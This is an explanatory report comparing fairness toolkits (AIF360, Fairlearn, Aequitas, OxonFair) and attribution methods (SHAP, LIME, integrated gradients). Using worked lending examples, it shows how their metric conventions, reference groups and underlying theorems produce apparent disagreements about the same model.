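# Do fairness and explainability toolkits give consistent answers about the same model?

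## What do these toolkits measure, and what would it mean for them to agree?

Fairness toolkits and explanation methods are software for examining an existing machine-learning model. A fairness toolkit is a code library that compares a model's decisions across groups of people, such as men and women. An explanation method scores how much each input, such as income or age, contributed to a single prediction. These scores are called feature attributions. The best-known tools of both kinds date from 2016 to 2018. They are free, and a data scientist can run several of them on one model in an afternoon, but the results often differ. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), 84% had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work.

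Suppose a hundred men and a hundred women apply for loans at a bank that uses a model to decide. A fairness library takes three columns of data (the decision on each applicant, whether the applicant would in fact repay, and the applicant's sex) and returns a few numbers about the two groups, for instance that the model approved 36% of the women and 60% of the men. An explanation method instead lists how much different factors raised or lowered one applicant's score. For a woman with a steady job and a large car loan whom the model refused, it might show that her existing debt lowered her score by 15 points, two late payments lowered it by 9, and her income raised it by 3.

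These two outputs cannot contradict each other. If the bank deletes sex from the model's inputs, the applicant's list will have no line for sex, but the gap of 24 percentage points between men and women may be as wide as before, because other inputs, such as occupation or hours worked, can carry much the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such inputs "redundant encodings" of the protected attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups. They also call the usual group tests "oblivious", because the result depends only on the decision, the true outcome and the group, not on the input features or the form of the model. So it makes sense to ask whether two fairness libraries agree, or whether two explanation methods do, but not whether a fairness library agrees with an explanation method.

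### The table of right and wrong decisions

The common group metrics are all calculated from one table of counts, called a confusion matrix. The one below uses invented numbers for the bank. "Positive" means that the model approved the loan.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would repay (60) | 50 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Men who would default (40) | 10 false positives (FP) | 30 true negatives (TN) |
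| Women who would repay (40) | 30 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Women who would default (60) | 6 false positives | 54 true negatives |

If the refused woman would have repaid, she is one of the ten false negatives in the third row. Fairness libraries use rates calculated by dividing these counts in different ways.

| Rate | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of the group that gets the loan | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 60% | 36% |
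| Base rate: share of the group that would repay | (TP + FN) / everyone in the group | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate: share of repayers whom the model approves | TP / (TP + FN) | 83% | 75% |
| False positive rate: share of defaulters whom the model approves | FP / (FP + TN) | 25% | 10% |
| Precision: share of approvals that turn out right | TP / (TP + FP) | 83% | 83% |

A fairness criterion requires one or two of these rates to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man). Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could satisfy it by approving the same percentage of men and women while choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women. They also object that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups would repay at different rates. *Common fairness metrics*, a page of the Fairlearn library's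 user guide, gives the defenders' reply that demographic parity suits cases where the data misrepresent the world, or where the data are accurate but the world they describe is unjust.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(approved | repays, woman) = P(approved | repays, man), and the same equality for applicants who default. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. Their looser version, equal opportunity, requires equality only for applicants who repay. Predictive parity compares repayment rates among approved applicants: P(repays | approved, woman) = P(repays | approved, man). The bank's model satisfies predictive parity, since five in six approved applicants of each sex repay, but it fails demographic parity and equalised odds.

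Whether a "positive" helps or harms the person who receives it depends on the application. For a loan, it is the outcome the applicant wants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) applies the same criteria to scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, where a positive is a high-risk label and a false positive harms the defendant. A high false positive rate therefore disadvantages a group in court but, at least from the borrower's side, favours it at the bank. A real bank also seldom knows how to fill in the "Refused" column, because it can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can compute selection rates and precision from its own records, but true and false positive rates require some assumption about those applicants.

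### How explanation methods score the inputs

SHAP divides the gap between the model's average prediction and a particular prediction among the inputs. If the average score is 62 and the refused woman's is 41, her scores for debt, late payments and income (minus 15, minus 9 and plus 3) add up to the gap of minus 21. The calculation reveals her inputs one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. The results are called Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions: the scores sum to the gap, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The attribution is unique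 only for a given way of representing a missing input. There are several ways, and most depend on the background data, the reference cases used to fill in missing values.

LIME explains a model's prediction for one case by approximating the model with a simpler one. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the method makes many altered copies of the case, runs the original model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original case. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In their first example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The linear model has to match the original model only near that case, a property they call local fidelity. They acknowledge that if the original model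 is highly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

A gradient method measures how fast the output changes when each input is changed slightly from its current value. It needs a model with usable derivatives, such as a neural network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate a weakness of this method with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it produced the whole rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral starting point, called the baseline, to the case being explained.

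The methods give different results even for a model that is just a weighted sum of its inputs. The gradient for income is the weight on income. The SHAP score, assuming the inputs are independent, is that weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the average income. An applicant with average income therefore gets a SHAP score of zero for income and a gradient equal to the weight, and both are correct.

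### Who made the libraries and what comes out of them

IBM Research developed AI Fairness 360, or AIF360. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) report in *AI Fairness 360* that the first version included over 71 metrics, because no single metric is best in all contexts. The user names the protected attribute and marks one group as privileged and one outcome as favourable. The toolkit then returns single numbers that compare the groups as a difference or a ratio. The LF AI Foundation, which supports open-source AI projects, accepted the toolkit as an incubation project (LF AI, 2020).

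Fairlearn began at Microsoft in May 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021. Its central component is MetricFrame, a table that holds any metric the user chooses, computed separately for each group (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023, *Fairlearn*). The user can then reduce the table to a difference or a ratio. The maintainers avoid legal terms, so their documentation uses "sensitive feature" where AIF360 uses "protected attribute". In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched practitioners try both libraries for the first time. They note that IBM recommends AIF360 only for allocation or risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes, a description that fits a loan model.

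A University of Chicago team built Aequitas and released it in May 2018 for policymakers as well as data scientists. To produce an audit report, the software computes a set of rates for each group, divides each by the rate of a reference group that the user picks, and checks whether the ratio falls within a tolerance (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, *Aequitas*, 2018). With the tolerance at 0.8, ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 pass, so the bank's ratio of 0.6 for women's selection rate fails. The figure of 0.8 echoes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags a group whose selection rate is under 80% of the comparison group's. Fairlearn's guide says the rule belongs to US federal employment law and has no validity elsewhere, which would include lending.

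The lime and shap packages come from the inventors of the two methods. The lime package returns a short list of inputs with positive or negative weights, and the user sets its length. The shap package returns a number for every input, along with the average prediction, which is the baseline for those numbers.

### Three causes of disagreement

When two of these tools give different results for the same unchanged model, they may be estimating different target quantities or using different conventions, or the difference may be due to chance. A target quantity is the exact quantity a tool is designed to estimate, as distinct from the estimate it produces.

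Fairness metrics can disagree because they measure different quantities. At the bank, an auditor who measures selection rates finds a gap of 24 points, while an auditor who measures precision finds none, and both calculations are correct. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* treats fairness as something that nobody can observe directly and each metric as one way of measuring it. It concludes that a conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds reflects different ideas of what is fair, which mathematics cannot reconcile. Metrics with the same name can also measure different quantities. Saleiro and colleagues use "statistical or demographic parity" to mean that every group makes up an equal share of all approvals. If three times as many men as women apply, a model can have equal selection rates and still fail that test badly.

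Attribution methods can look almost identical and still measure different things. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose an applicant's score is the lower of two ratings, 1 for income and 3 for credit history, so her score is 1. Measured from a baseline of zero on both ratings, integrated gradients attributes the whole score to income, because income is the lower rating at every point along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values attribute half the score to each rating, because they average over the two orders in which the ratings can be raised from zero, and in each order the score rises only when the second rating is raised. Both methods use the same baseline, and both sets of attributions add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented one of the two methods, admit that preferring either result "seems somewhat subjective".

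Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalise this point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Every method they survey depends on choices about what it means for an input to be absent, what to compare the case with, which path to follow between the two, which cases count as nearby, or what quantity to pass back through a network's layers. They argue that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed. An exception is when two programs estimate Shapley values for the same model, using the same background data and treatment of absent inputs. If their results differ, at least one is inaccurate.

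A difference in convention is a smaller disagreement, in which two libraries summarise the same rates differently. The bank's true positive rates are about 8 points apart and its false positive rates 15 points apart. For equalised odds, Fairlearn returns the larger gap, 15, while AIF360's nearest equivalent is the mean of the two, just under 12. A maximum and a mean are also different quantities, so the distinction between this cause and the previous one is not perfectly sharp. A workable test is whether both results can be calculated from the same rates for each group. The Fairlearn and AIF360 results can, whereas true positive rates cannot be calculated from selection rates alone.

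Some tools draw random samples, so their results can vary between runs. LIME randomly generates its altered copies each time it runs, and a new set can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies count for little, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in it that users should not overlook. A tool's noise floor is the variation between runs when only the random draws change, and a disagreement between two tools means little unless it exceeds the noise floor of both. The fairness metrics above have no noise floor because they are calculated by counting and dividing, so the same decisions always give the same number. The version of SHAP for tree-based models is also exact.

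Fairness metrics and attributions therefore need different standards for agreement. Two fairness libraries that compute the same quantity from the same decisions should return the same number. Attributions often come in different units, such as a slope from one method and a share of a gap from another, so researchers usually compare how the methods rank the inputs. They often use a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

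### When the model changes instead of the tool

All of this assumes one fixed model. Other studies keep the explanation method fixed and change the model, and their results can be mistaken for disagreement between tools. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets, kept the cases where all five made the same yes-or-no prediction, and compared their SHAP scores. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. For US defendants whom two of the models both rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in one model and age in the other.

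SHAP was applied to two different functions there, so the difference in scores doesn't show that SHAP is inconsistent. One model adds up weighted inputs and cannot represent an interaction, such as education mattering more for people with long experience. The other builds decision trees, which can represent interactions, and its SHAP scores reflect that. The condition of "identical predictions" is also looser than it sounds, because two models can both predict yes with quite different degrees of confidence. As a control, Thackshanaramana retrained the tree-based model with new random seeds and got a correlation of 1.000, against 0.369 between the two kinds of model. That control may be weaker than it looks, because XGBoost, the program used, makes no random draws at its default settings, so the retraining may have produced the same model twice. The gap between the two kinds of model does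 not depend on the control, and it matters a good deal to a bank choosing which model to deploy. To find out whether its tools agree, though, the bank has to settle on one model first and then change only the tool.

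## Do fairness libraries report the same number for the same decisions?

Libraries that receive the same decisions, outcomes and groups should agree on each group's selection rate and its true and false positive rates. They differ in how they reduce those rates to a single number. A library can subtract one group's rate from another's or divide one by the other, and with more than two groups it also needs a rule for which groups to compare. AIF360, Fairlearn, Aequitas and OxonFair, a newer toolkit from the University of Oxford, follow different rules.

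With two groups, the libraries' rules give nearly the same result. For the bank that approved 60% of men and 36% of women, AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so a user who marks men as privileged gets −0.24. Fairlearn subtracts the smallest rate from the largest and returns 0.24. The minus sign shows that women had the lower rate, while Fairlearn's figure would be the same if the two rates were swapped. The ratio of the rates is 0.6 in both libraries. Aequitas also gives 0.6 if men are the reference group, and 1.67 if women are, but both figures fall outside its usual band of 0.8 to 1.25. The upper limit of that band is the reciprocal of the lower one, so with only two groups the choice of reference never changes the verdict.

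### One model, three groups

Suppose that another lender's model has decided on 1,600 applicants from three ethnic groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Creditworthy applicants | 500 | 80 | 160 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 400 | 48 | 112 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 100 | 24 | 72 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
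| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The libraries should all agree on the last three rows. Their documented formulas then turn the selection rates into these ratios:

| Library and setting | Calculation | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360, with B and C together against A | (256 / 600) / 0.50 | 0.85 | Passes |
| Fairlearn, lowest rate over highest | 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.72 | Fails |
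| OxonFair, average over pairs of groups | mean of 0.72, 0.92 and 0.78 | 0.81 | Passes |
| Aequitas, with A as the reference | each group's rate / 0.50 | B 0.72, C 0.92 | B fails, C passes |
| Aequitas, with B as the reference | each group's rate / 0.36 | A 1.39, C 1.28 | Both fail |

The AIF360 result comes from pooling B and C. When a user lists several groups as unprivileged, the library treats everyone in them as one group. Because C has twice as many applicants as B, the pooled rate of 0.43 is closer to C's rate than to B's, which largely hides B's low rate. The lender could cut B's selection rate to 0.28, little more than half of A's, before the pooled ratio fell below 0.8. A user who lists only B as unprivileged gets 0.72, the same as in Fairlearn. In its original setting, US employment, the four-fifths rule compares each group with the group that has the highest rate, so 0.72 is closer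 to the rule.

Pooling is a common way to fit data with several groups into AIF360. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) list AIF360 as supporting only two groups. To compare its bias-reduction methods with their own, they had to recode race as white or everyone else. AIF360 has some inequality indices that cover all groups at once, but its selection-rate ratio and difference always compare two groups.

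OxonFair's ratio passes for a different reason: the average includes the comparatively small gap between A and C. Its standard difference is also an average, the mean of the three gaps of 0.14, 0.10 and 0.04, which is 0.093, against Fairlearn's 0.14. With three groups, this average is always two-thirds of the largest gap, because the two smaller gaps add up to the largest one. OxonFair also has a setting that returns the largest gap, so here too the user can reproduce Fairlearn's figure. Delaney and colleagues recommend concentrating on the table of results for each group, which directly shows whether one group has low accuracy or a low selection rate.

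### The choice of reference group

In Aequitas, the user can name a reference group or have the software pick either the largest group or the group with the lowest value of the metric. In the lender's data, group C passes with a ratio of 0.92 when compared with A, the largest group, but the same decisions fail with a ratio of 1.28 when C is compared with B, which has the lowest selection rate. The lowest-value option also picks a reference separately for each metric, so one set of results can compare the same group with different references in different columns. Here, the reference is B for selection rates but A for false negative rates, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses.

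The overall verdict is more stable than the verdicts on single groups. According to Aequitas' *Understanding Output*, the report calls a model fair only if it passes every fairness metric, and otherwise lists the groups that it affects unfairly. The lender's model fails whichever group is the reference, because A and B are too far apart and at least one comparison shows it. But a reference group with a selection rate between theirs can hide such a gap. If C's selection rate were 0.42, the ratios against C would be 1.19 for A and 0.86 for B. Both would pass, although B's rate would be only 72% of A's.

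By default, Fairlearn compares groups with one another and needs no reference group, but it can also compare each group with the overall rate. The lender approves 47% of all applicants, so this option shrinks B's gap from 14 points to 11. The overall rate is close to A's because group A makes up most of the applicants, but B's low rate brings it down slightly.

A ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or mistakes. The model approves 70% of the creditworthy applicants in group C and 80% of those in group A, a ratio of 0.88, which passes. It refuses the other 30% in group C and 20% in group A, a ratio of 1.5, which fails. The difference between the groups is 10 points either way. The two ratios diverge more when approval rates are close to 100%. If a model approves 96% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of approvals is 0.98 but the ratio of refusals is 2. Aequitas'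 default plots show false negative rates, not true positive rates, so a user who compares them with another library's true positive ratios may see a conflict where none exists.

### When two gaps cancel out

Equalised odds involves two rates, so a library has to combine two gaps as well as several groups. AIF360's average odds difference is

½ [(FPR of unprivileged − FPR of privileged) + (TPR of unprivileged − TPR of privileged)]

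where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. With C as the unprivileged group and A as the privileged one, the first gap is +0.10 and the second is −0.10, so the result is zero. The documentation for this metric includes the sentence "A value of 0 indicates equality of odds", but here both rates differ by 10 points. Equal odds always produce a zero, but a zero doesn't guarantee equal odds.

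Fairlearn's equalised odds difference returns the larger of the two gaps in absolute value, which is 0.10. AIF360 has two other metrics that avoid the cancellation. One averages the absolute gaps, and the other, which has the same name as Fairlearn's, returns the larger gap. For the bank with two groups, this last metric gives 15 points, the same as Fairlearn. Users of current AIF360 can therefore get Fairlearn's result for two groups, but only if they choose this metric.

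| Equalised odds metric | A and C only | All three groups |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360, average odds difference | 0 | −0.03 (B and C pooled) |
| AIF360, average absolute odds difference | 0.10 | 0.10 (B and C pooled) |
| AIF360, equalized odds difference | 0.10 | 0.13 (B and C pooled) |
| Fairlearn, mean option | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Fairlearn, default (worst case) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A contributor proposed adding an average odds function to Fairlearn, partly because AIF360 had one. In the public review, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, a maintainer noticed that AIF360's formula lets the two signs "cancel out". Another was "very surprised", since the point of looking at the two rates separately is to keep one from hiding the other. Instead of adding a new function, they gave the existing one an option to average the absolute values of the gaps. One reviewer had doubts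 even about that, because a very good result on one rate could still make up for a bad result on the other, and advised users to compute the two rates separately.

The signed average still works as a measure of leniency, since it is positive when the model approves more people from the unprivileged group, creditworthy or not. By that measure the lender treats A and C alike, but the model is less accurate for group C, where it turns down more of the good applicants and accepts more of the bad ones. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for the Jurity library, gives a formula for "average odds" that reverses the true positive gap and so measures this difference in accuracy. For A and C it gives 0.10 or −0.10, depending on which group comes first. For the bank's men and women it gives about 3 points, because their gaps cancel in Jurity's formula and add up in AIF360's. Two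 libraries can therefore report "average odds" for the same decisions, and either can return almost zero where the other returns a clear gap.

Libraries also agree on some metrics, though not always independently. According to *Equalized odds*, a help page for the R library yardstick, the library's default is the largest gap between any two groups, as in Fairlearn. Yardstick uses specificity, the share of actual negatives that the model classifies correctly, instead of the false positive rate. Since the two add up to 1, the gap is the same size. Agreement between Oracle's fairness library and AIF360 is weaker evidence that a figure is right. According to a comment in Oracle's *Source code for guardian_ai.fairness.metrics.model*, the developers rely on AIF360 for the more complicated metrics, so an error in AIF360 could appear in both.

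The same equalised odds result can look much worse as a ratio than as a difference. Groups A and C are 0.10 apart, but the ratio of their true positive rates is 0.88 and the ratio of their false positive rates is 0.67. Fairlearn returns the smaller ratio, 0.67, by default.

### Shared names and different quantities

Libraries can also seem to disagree when they use the same name for different metrics. An older edition of the Fairlearn user guide lists "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity. In AIF360, disparate impact is a specific ratio of selection rates, and the difference between those rates is called the statistical parity difference. Two analysts could therefore report a disparate impact of 0.14 and 0.72 for groups A and B and both be right, because the first is reporting the difference and the second the ratio. A reader who mistook the 0.14 for a ratio would think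 the disparity was much larger than it is.

The clash is more serious in Aequitas, because Saleiro and colleagues use "demographic parity" for equal shares of all approvals and call equal selection rates "parity on impact". In the lender's data, group B has 72 approvals and group A has 500, a ratio of 0.14. Group B would fail at the 0.8 threshold even if the model approved all 200 of its applicants, because it would need 400 approvals to pass. The software labels a group's share of all approvals the "predicted positive rate", which many readers would take to mean the selection rate, and labels the selection rate "predicted prevalence". In the documentation's example, the model passes the test based on selection rates, but many racial groups fail the one based on shares of approvals.

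AIF360 also has "generalized" versions of its true and false positive rates, which use the model's scores instead of the final decisions. A creditworthy applicant with a score of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a true positive, whether or not the lender approved the loan. These metrics can change when a lender recalibrates its scores, even if no decision changes.

### How certain is the failure?

All the numbers so far describe these particular 1,600 applicants. A lender usually wants to know how its model treats applicants in general, and group B contains only 200 people. The standard way to put an interval around a ratio uses its logarithm, whose standard error here is

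√[(1 − 0.36) / 72 + (1 − 0.50) / 500] ≈ 0.099

where 72 and 500 are the numbers of approvals in groups B and A. The 95% interval for 0.72 then runs from about 0.59 to just under 0.88. It includes 0.8, so the data can't establish that the model fails the four-fifths rule. The same calculation for the pooled ratio of 0.85 gives an interval of 0.76 to 0.95, so the pass is uncertain too.

There is still good evidence of a gap between A and B. Both intervals exclude 1, and the selection rates differ by 14 points, give or take 7. Aequitas can run significance tests, with a default threshold of 0.05, and a standard test of the difference between A and B would easily meet it. But that test only checks whether the two rates differ at all. It is harder to determine whether B's rate is less than four-fifths of A's, and 200 people are too few to do so.

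Sampling error affects the libraries' formulas differently, but it doesn't explain why they disagree, since they all use the same sample. Suppose that all three groups had a true selection rate of 50%. The signed difference between two groups would average zero, because it would be positive in some samples and negative in others. The gap between the highest and lowest rates can't be negative, and with groups of these sizes it would average about 4.5 points from chance alone. OxonFair's average gap would be about 3 points. Smaller groups, or more of them, would raise both figures. An auditor who splits applicants by race, sex and age together can therefore expect a worst-case metric to look worse even if the model treats everyone alike.

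Delaney and colleagues tested a model on US data about criminal defendants. Only 350 people in the test set were labelled "Other", and they report that this small number made most fairness metrics unstable. They had adjusted the model until the gap in selection rates was below 2.5 points in the training data, but it was 9.7 points in the test data. Some of the increase may have occurred because the method had to infer each defendant's race.

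### Published comparisons

Very few studies have run the same decisions through several fairness libraries and published the results side by side. Most published comparisons cover other topics, such as how well the libraries' methods reduce bias or how easy they are to use. The differences above follow from documented formulas, which anyone can check by hand, but only running the software would reveal a programming error or a changed default.

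*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for clinical models and briefly compares it with Fairlearn 0.13 on the same model. Fairlearn gave a demographic parity difference of 0.086 and an equalised odds difference of 0.113. RISED computes neither, so the two can be compared directly only on AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. The gap in AUC between the best and worst groups was 0.031 in Fairlearn and 0.059 in RISED.

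The two tools compared different groups. The Fairlearn figure covers racial groups only, while RISED takes the highest and lowest AUC across race, sex, age and insurance together. The lowest was 0.923, for patients aged 75 and over, and the highest was 0.982, for patients whose race was recorded as "Other". Those groups can overlap, so the gap of 0.059 isn't a comparison between separate groups of patients. Combining the attributes also departs from the paper's own definition, which applies the test within one demographic attribute at a time. An analyst who ran Fairlearn on each attribute and subtracted the lowest result overall from the highest should also get 0.059.

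The choice matters because RISED's limit is 0.05, which 0.031 meets and 0.059 exceeds. But Bellibatlu and colleagues called the 0.059 result inconclusive, because its 95% interval, 0.042 to 0.066, includes the limit. They pass or fail a model only if the whole interval is on one side of the limit. The same rule would make both of the lender's ratios, 0.72 and 0.85, inconclusive, so the verdicts would no longer contradict each other, though the numbers would still differ. The comparison with Fairlearn is limited evidence because 0.059 comes from a model trained and tested on simulated patients.

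In an earlier study, *Analyzing Fairness of Computer Vision and Natural Language Processing Models*, Rashed, Kallich and Eltayeb (2024) tested whether several bias-reduction methods work better in sequence than one at a time. They first measured the original models with Fairlearn and AIF360, so their results also allow a comparison of the two libraries. One model used text from Californian medical reviews to predict whether a patient needed urgent intervention, and was about 98.1% accurate in both sets of tests. Fairlearn's demographic parity difference for this model was 27.4%, while AIF360's statistical parity difference was 19.8%.

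Those two metrics would be the same size if they compared the same two groups, so a likely explanation is that they compared different ones. The protected attributes were gender and age group. With several age groups, Fairlearn would report the gap between the highest and lowest rates, while AIF360 would need the user to sort the age groups into two. The rates for each group would show whether this explains the difference, but the paper's tables give only the summary metrics. The paper therefore shows that two published audits of one model can differ by 7.6 points, but it doesn't establish the cause.

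The same study's results for a vision model, which predicted a person's age group from a photograph, are not comparable between the two libraries. The original model was 66% accurate in the Fairlearn tests and 70.5% accurate in the AIF360 tests, so the libraries may not have received the same predictions. The paper's largest bias figure for Fairlearn, 55%, is a gap in selection rates, while its largest for AIF360, 58.6%, is a Theil index, which measures inequality. The two figures are close, but they don't show that the libraries agree because they measure different things. Rashed and colleagues also name gender and ethnicity as the protected attributes for this model in one passage and age group in another.

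### When there is no decision to count

Everything so far assumes a yes-or-no decision. A model that predicts an amount, such as a patient's medical costs, has no approvals to count, and Fairlearn's demographic parity function doesn't cover it. A user can still compare the average prediction for each group, but two groups can have the same average and very different distributions. A full test would compare the whole distributions, which requires estimation.

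One approach calculates how much more common each predicted value is in one group than in the other. If y is a prediction and the groups are 1 and 0, the quantity is P(y | group 1) / P(y | group 0), which equals 1 for every y when the distributions match. Bayes' rule turns this into a problem that standard software can handle:

P(y | group 1) / P(y | group 0) = [P(group 1 | y) / P(group 0 | y)] × [P(group 0) / P(group 1)]

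The fairness tool trains a second, smaller model to guess a person's group from the prediction y, and puts that model's probabilities into the formula. If the predictions contain no information about the group, the result is close to 1. Earlier work, including the Python package dalex, used logistic regression as the second model. The user sees only the final fairness score and may not know that it depends on the choice of second model.

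In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) tested how much the choice of estimator matters. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets, covering law students' grades, crime rates in US communities and medical insurance costs. They then scored every model's fairness several times, changing only the hidden estimator, and used rank correlations to check whether the estimators ranked the 22 models in the same order.

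Logistic regression and two close relatives, ridge and lasso, gave correlations of 0.87 or more throughout. When the researchers replaced ridge with a more flexible logistic regression that used a polynomial kernel, the correlations for the regression counterpart of demographic parity were 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 on the three datasets. With only 22 models, none of these can be distinguished from zero. Some other pairs of estimators were clearly negatively correlated. On the insurance data, the correlation between two flexible estimators, one with a polynomial kernel and one with a Gaussian kernel, was −0.67, so models that looked fairer by one tended to look less fair by the other.

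The simple estimators are variants of one method and can share its errors, so their close agreement doesn't show that they are right. With a single prediction as input, logistic regression can only represent a ratio that steadily rises or falls as the prediction increases. If one group has more predictions at both extremes, logistic regression will miss much of the difference between the groups. A flexible estimator can capture such a pattern, but it can also fit random variation.

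To find out why, Almajed and colleagues generated 40 artificial datasets with different-sized gaps between the groups. The estimators disagreed more as the gap grew. One reason may be that their probabilities for a person's group get close to 0 or 1, where the formula magnifies tiny differences. A probability of 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1, and 0.9999 means odds of 9,999 to 1, so two estimators that differ by less than a thousandth can produce ratios that differ tenfold. The researchers suspect that other factors also contribute. If they are right about the extreme probabilities, the scores are least dependable where the groups differ most, and auditors have the most reason to measure fairness there.

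## Why can one model pass one fairness metric and fail another?

Fairness metrics can conflict even when a single library computes all of them from the same decisions. This happens because, when two groups have different base rates, it is mathematically impossible for their selection rates, error rates and precision to all match, except in a few special cases.

### The identity behind the conflict

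Take a group of N loan applicants with base rate p, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR. The model approves TPR × p × N applicants who would repay and FPR × (1 − p) × N who would default. In terms of precision, also called positive predictive value or PPV, the ratio of wrong approvals to right ones is

(1 − PPV) / PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

Rearranging this gives an identity that Chouldechova used to show that predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates:

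FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For any model and any group, the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate equals [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision, and that precision is strictly between 0 and 1, this ratio differs between them, so their true and false positive rates can't both be equal.

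Suppose a model decides on 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants, and makes errors at the same rates in both groups.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay, approved | 400 | 240 |
| Would default, approved | 100 | 140 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.63 |

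The model satisfies equalised odds exactly, but its ratio of selection rates is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule, and it misses predictive parity by 17 points. When equalised odds holds, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), here 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If base rates differ, the gap in selection rates disappears only when TPR equals FPR, and such a model is useless because it approves defaulters and repayers at the same rate.

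Fixing one metric makes another worse. To raise precision for younger applicants to 0.80 while still approving 80% of those who would repay, the lender would have to cut that group's false positive rate to 8.6%, which would violate equalised odds. To equalise selection rates by lending to more younger applicants, it would have to approve another 120, but only 60 of those it refused would repay. Even if it approved all 60, the other 60 loans would go to defaulters, and precision would be 0.60.

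### The general theorem and its exceptions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions on probability scores, before the scores are turned into decisions. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. The two balance conditions require that people who turn out positive, such as borrowers who repay, have the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out negative do too. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

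The reason takes a few lines. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of those who would repay and y the average score of those who would default. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), only one value of p solves this equation, so both groups must have the same base rate. Equal base rates don't guarantee a useful model, because a lender could then meet all three conditions by giving every applicant the same score.

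Chouldechova's identity has one more exception. A model that never approves a defaulter has a false positive rate of 0 and a precision of 1 in both groups. It can therefore satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity while refusing, say, half of the repayers in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem rules this out because calibration also covers the people the model refuses, and a larger share of them would have repaid in the group with the higher base rate.

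*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that the conflict also arises between every pair of the three main families of criteria, in versions that cover the whole distribution of scores. When base rates differ, the analogues of demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold only if the score has no predictive value. Those of equalised odds and calibration can both hold only if the score is perfect, and those of demographic parity and calibration can never both hold. The title refers to a broader theorem that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite checklist of criteria and still violate another. But a "criterion" in this theorem can be any comparison of group averages. If older applicants have had their bank accounts for longer, that difference counts as a violation, whether or not the model uses it. The theorem shows that no checklist can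 rule out every difference between groups, but many of those differences would not seem unfair to anyone.

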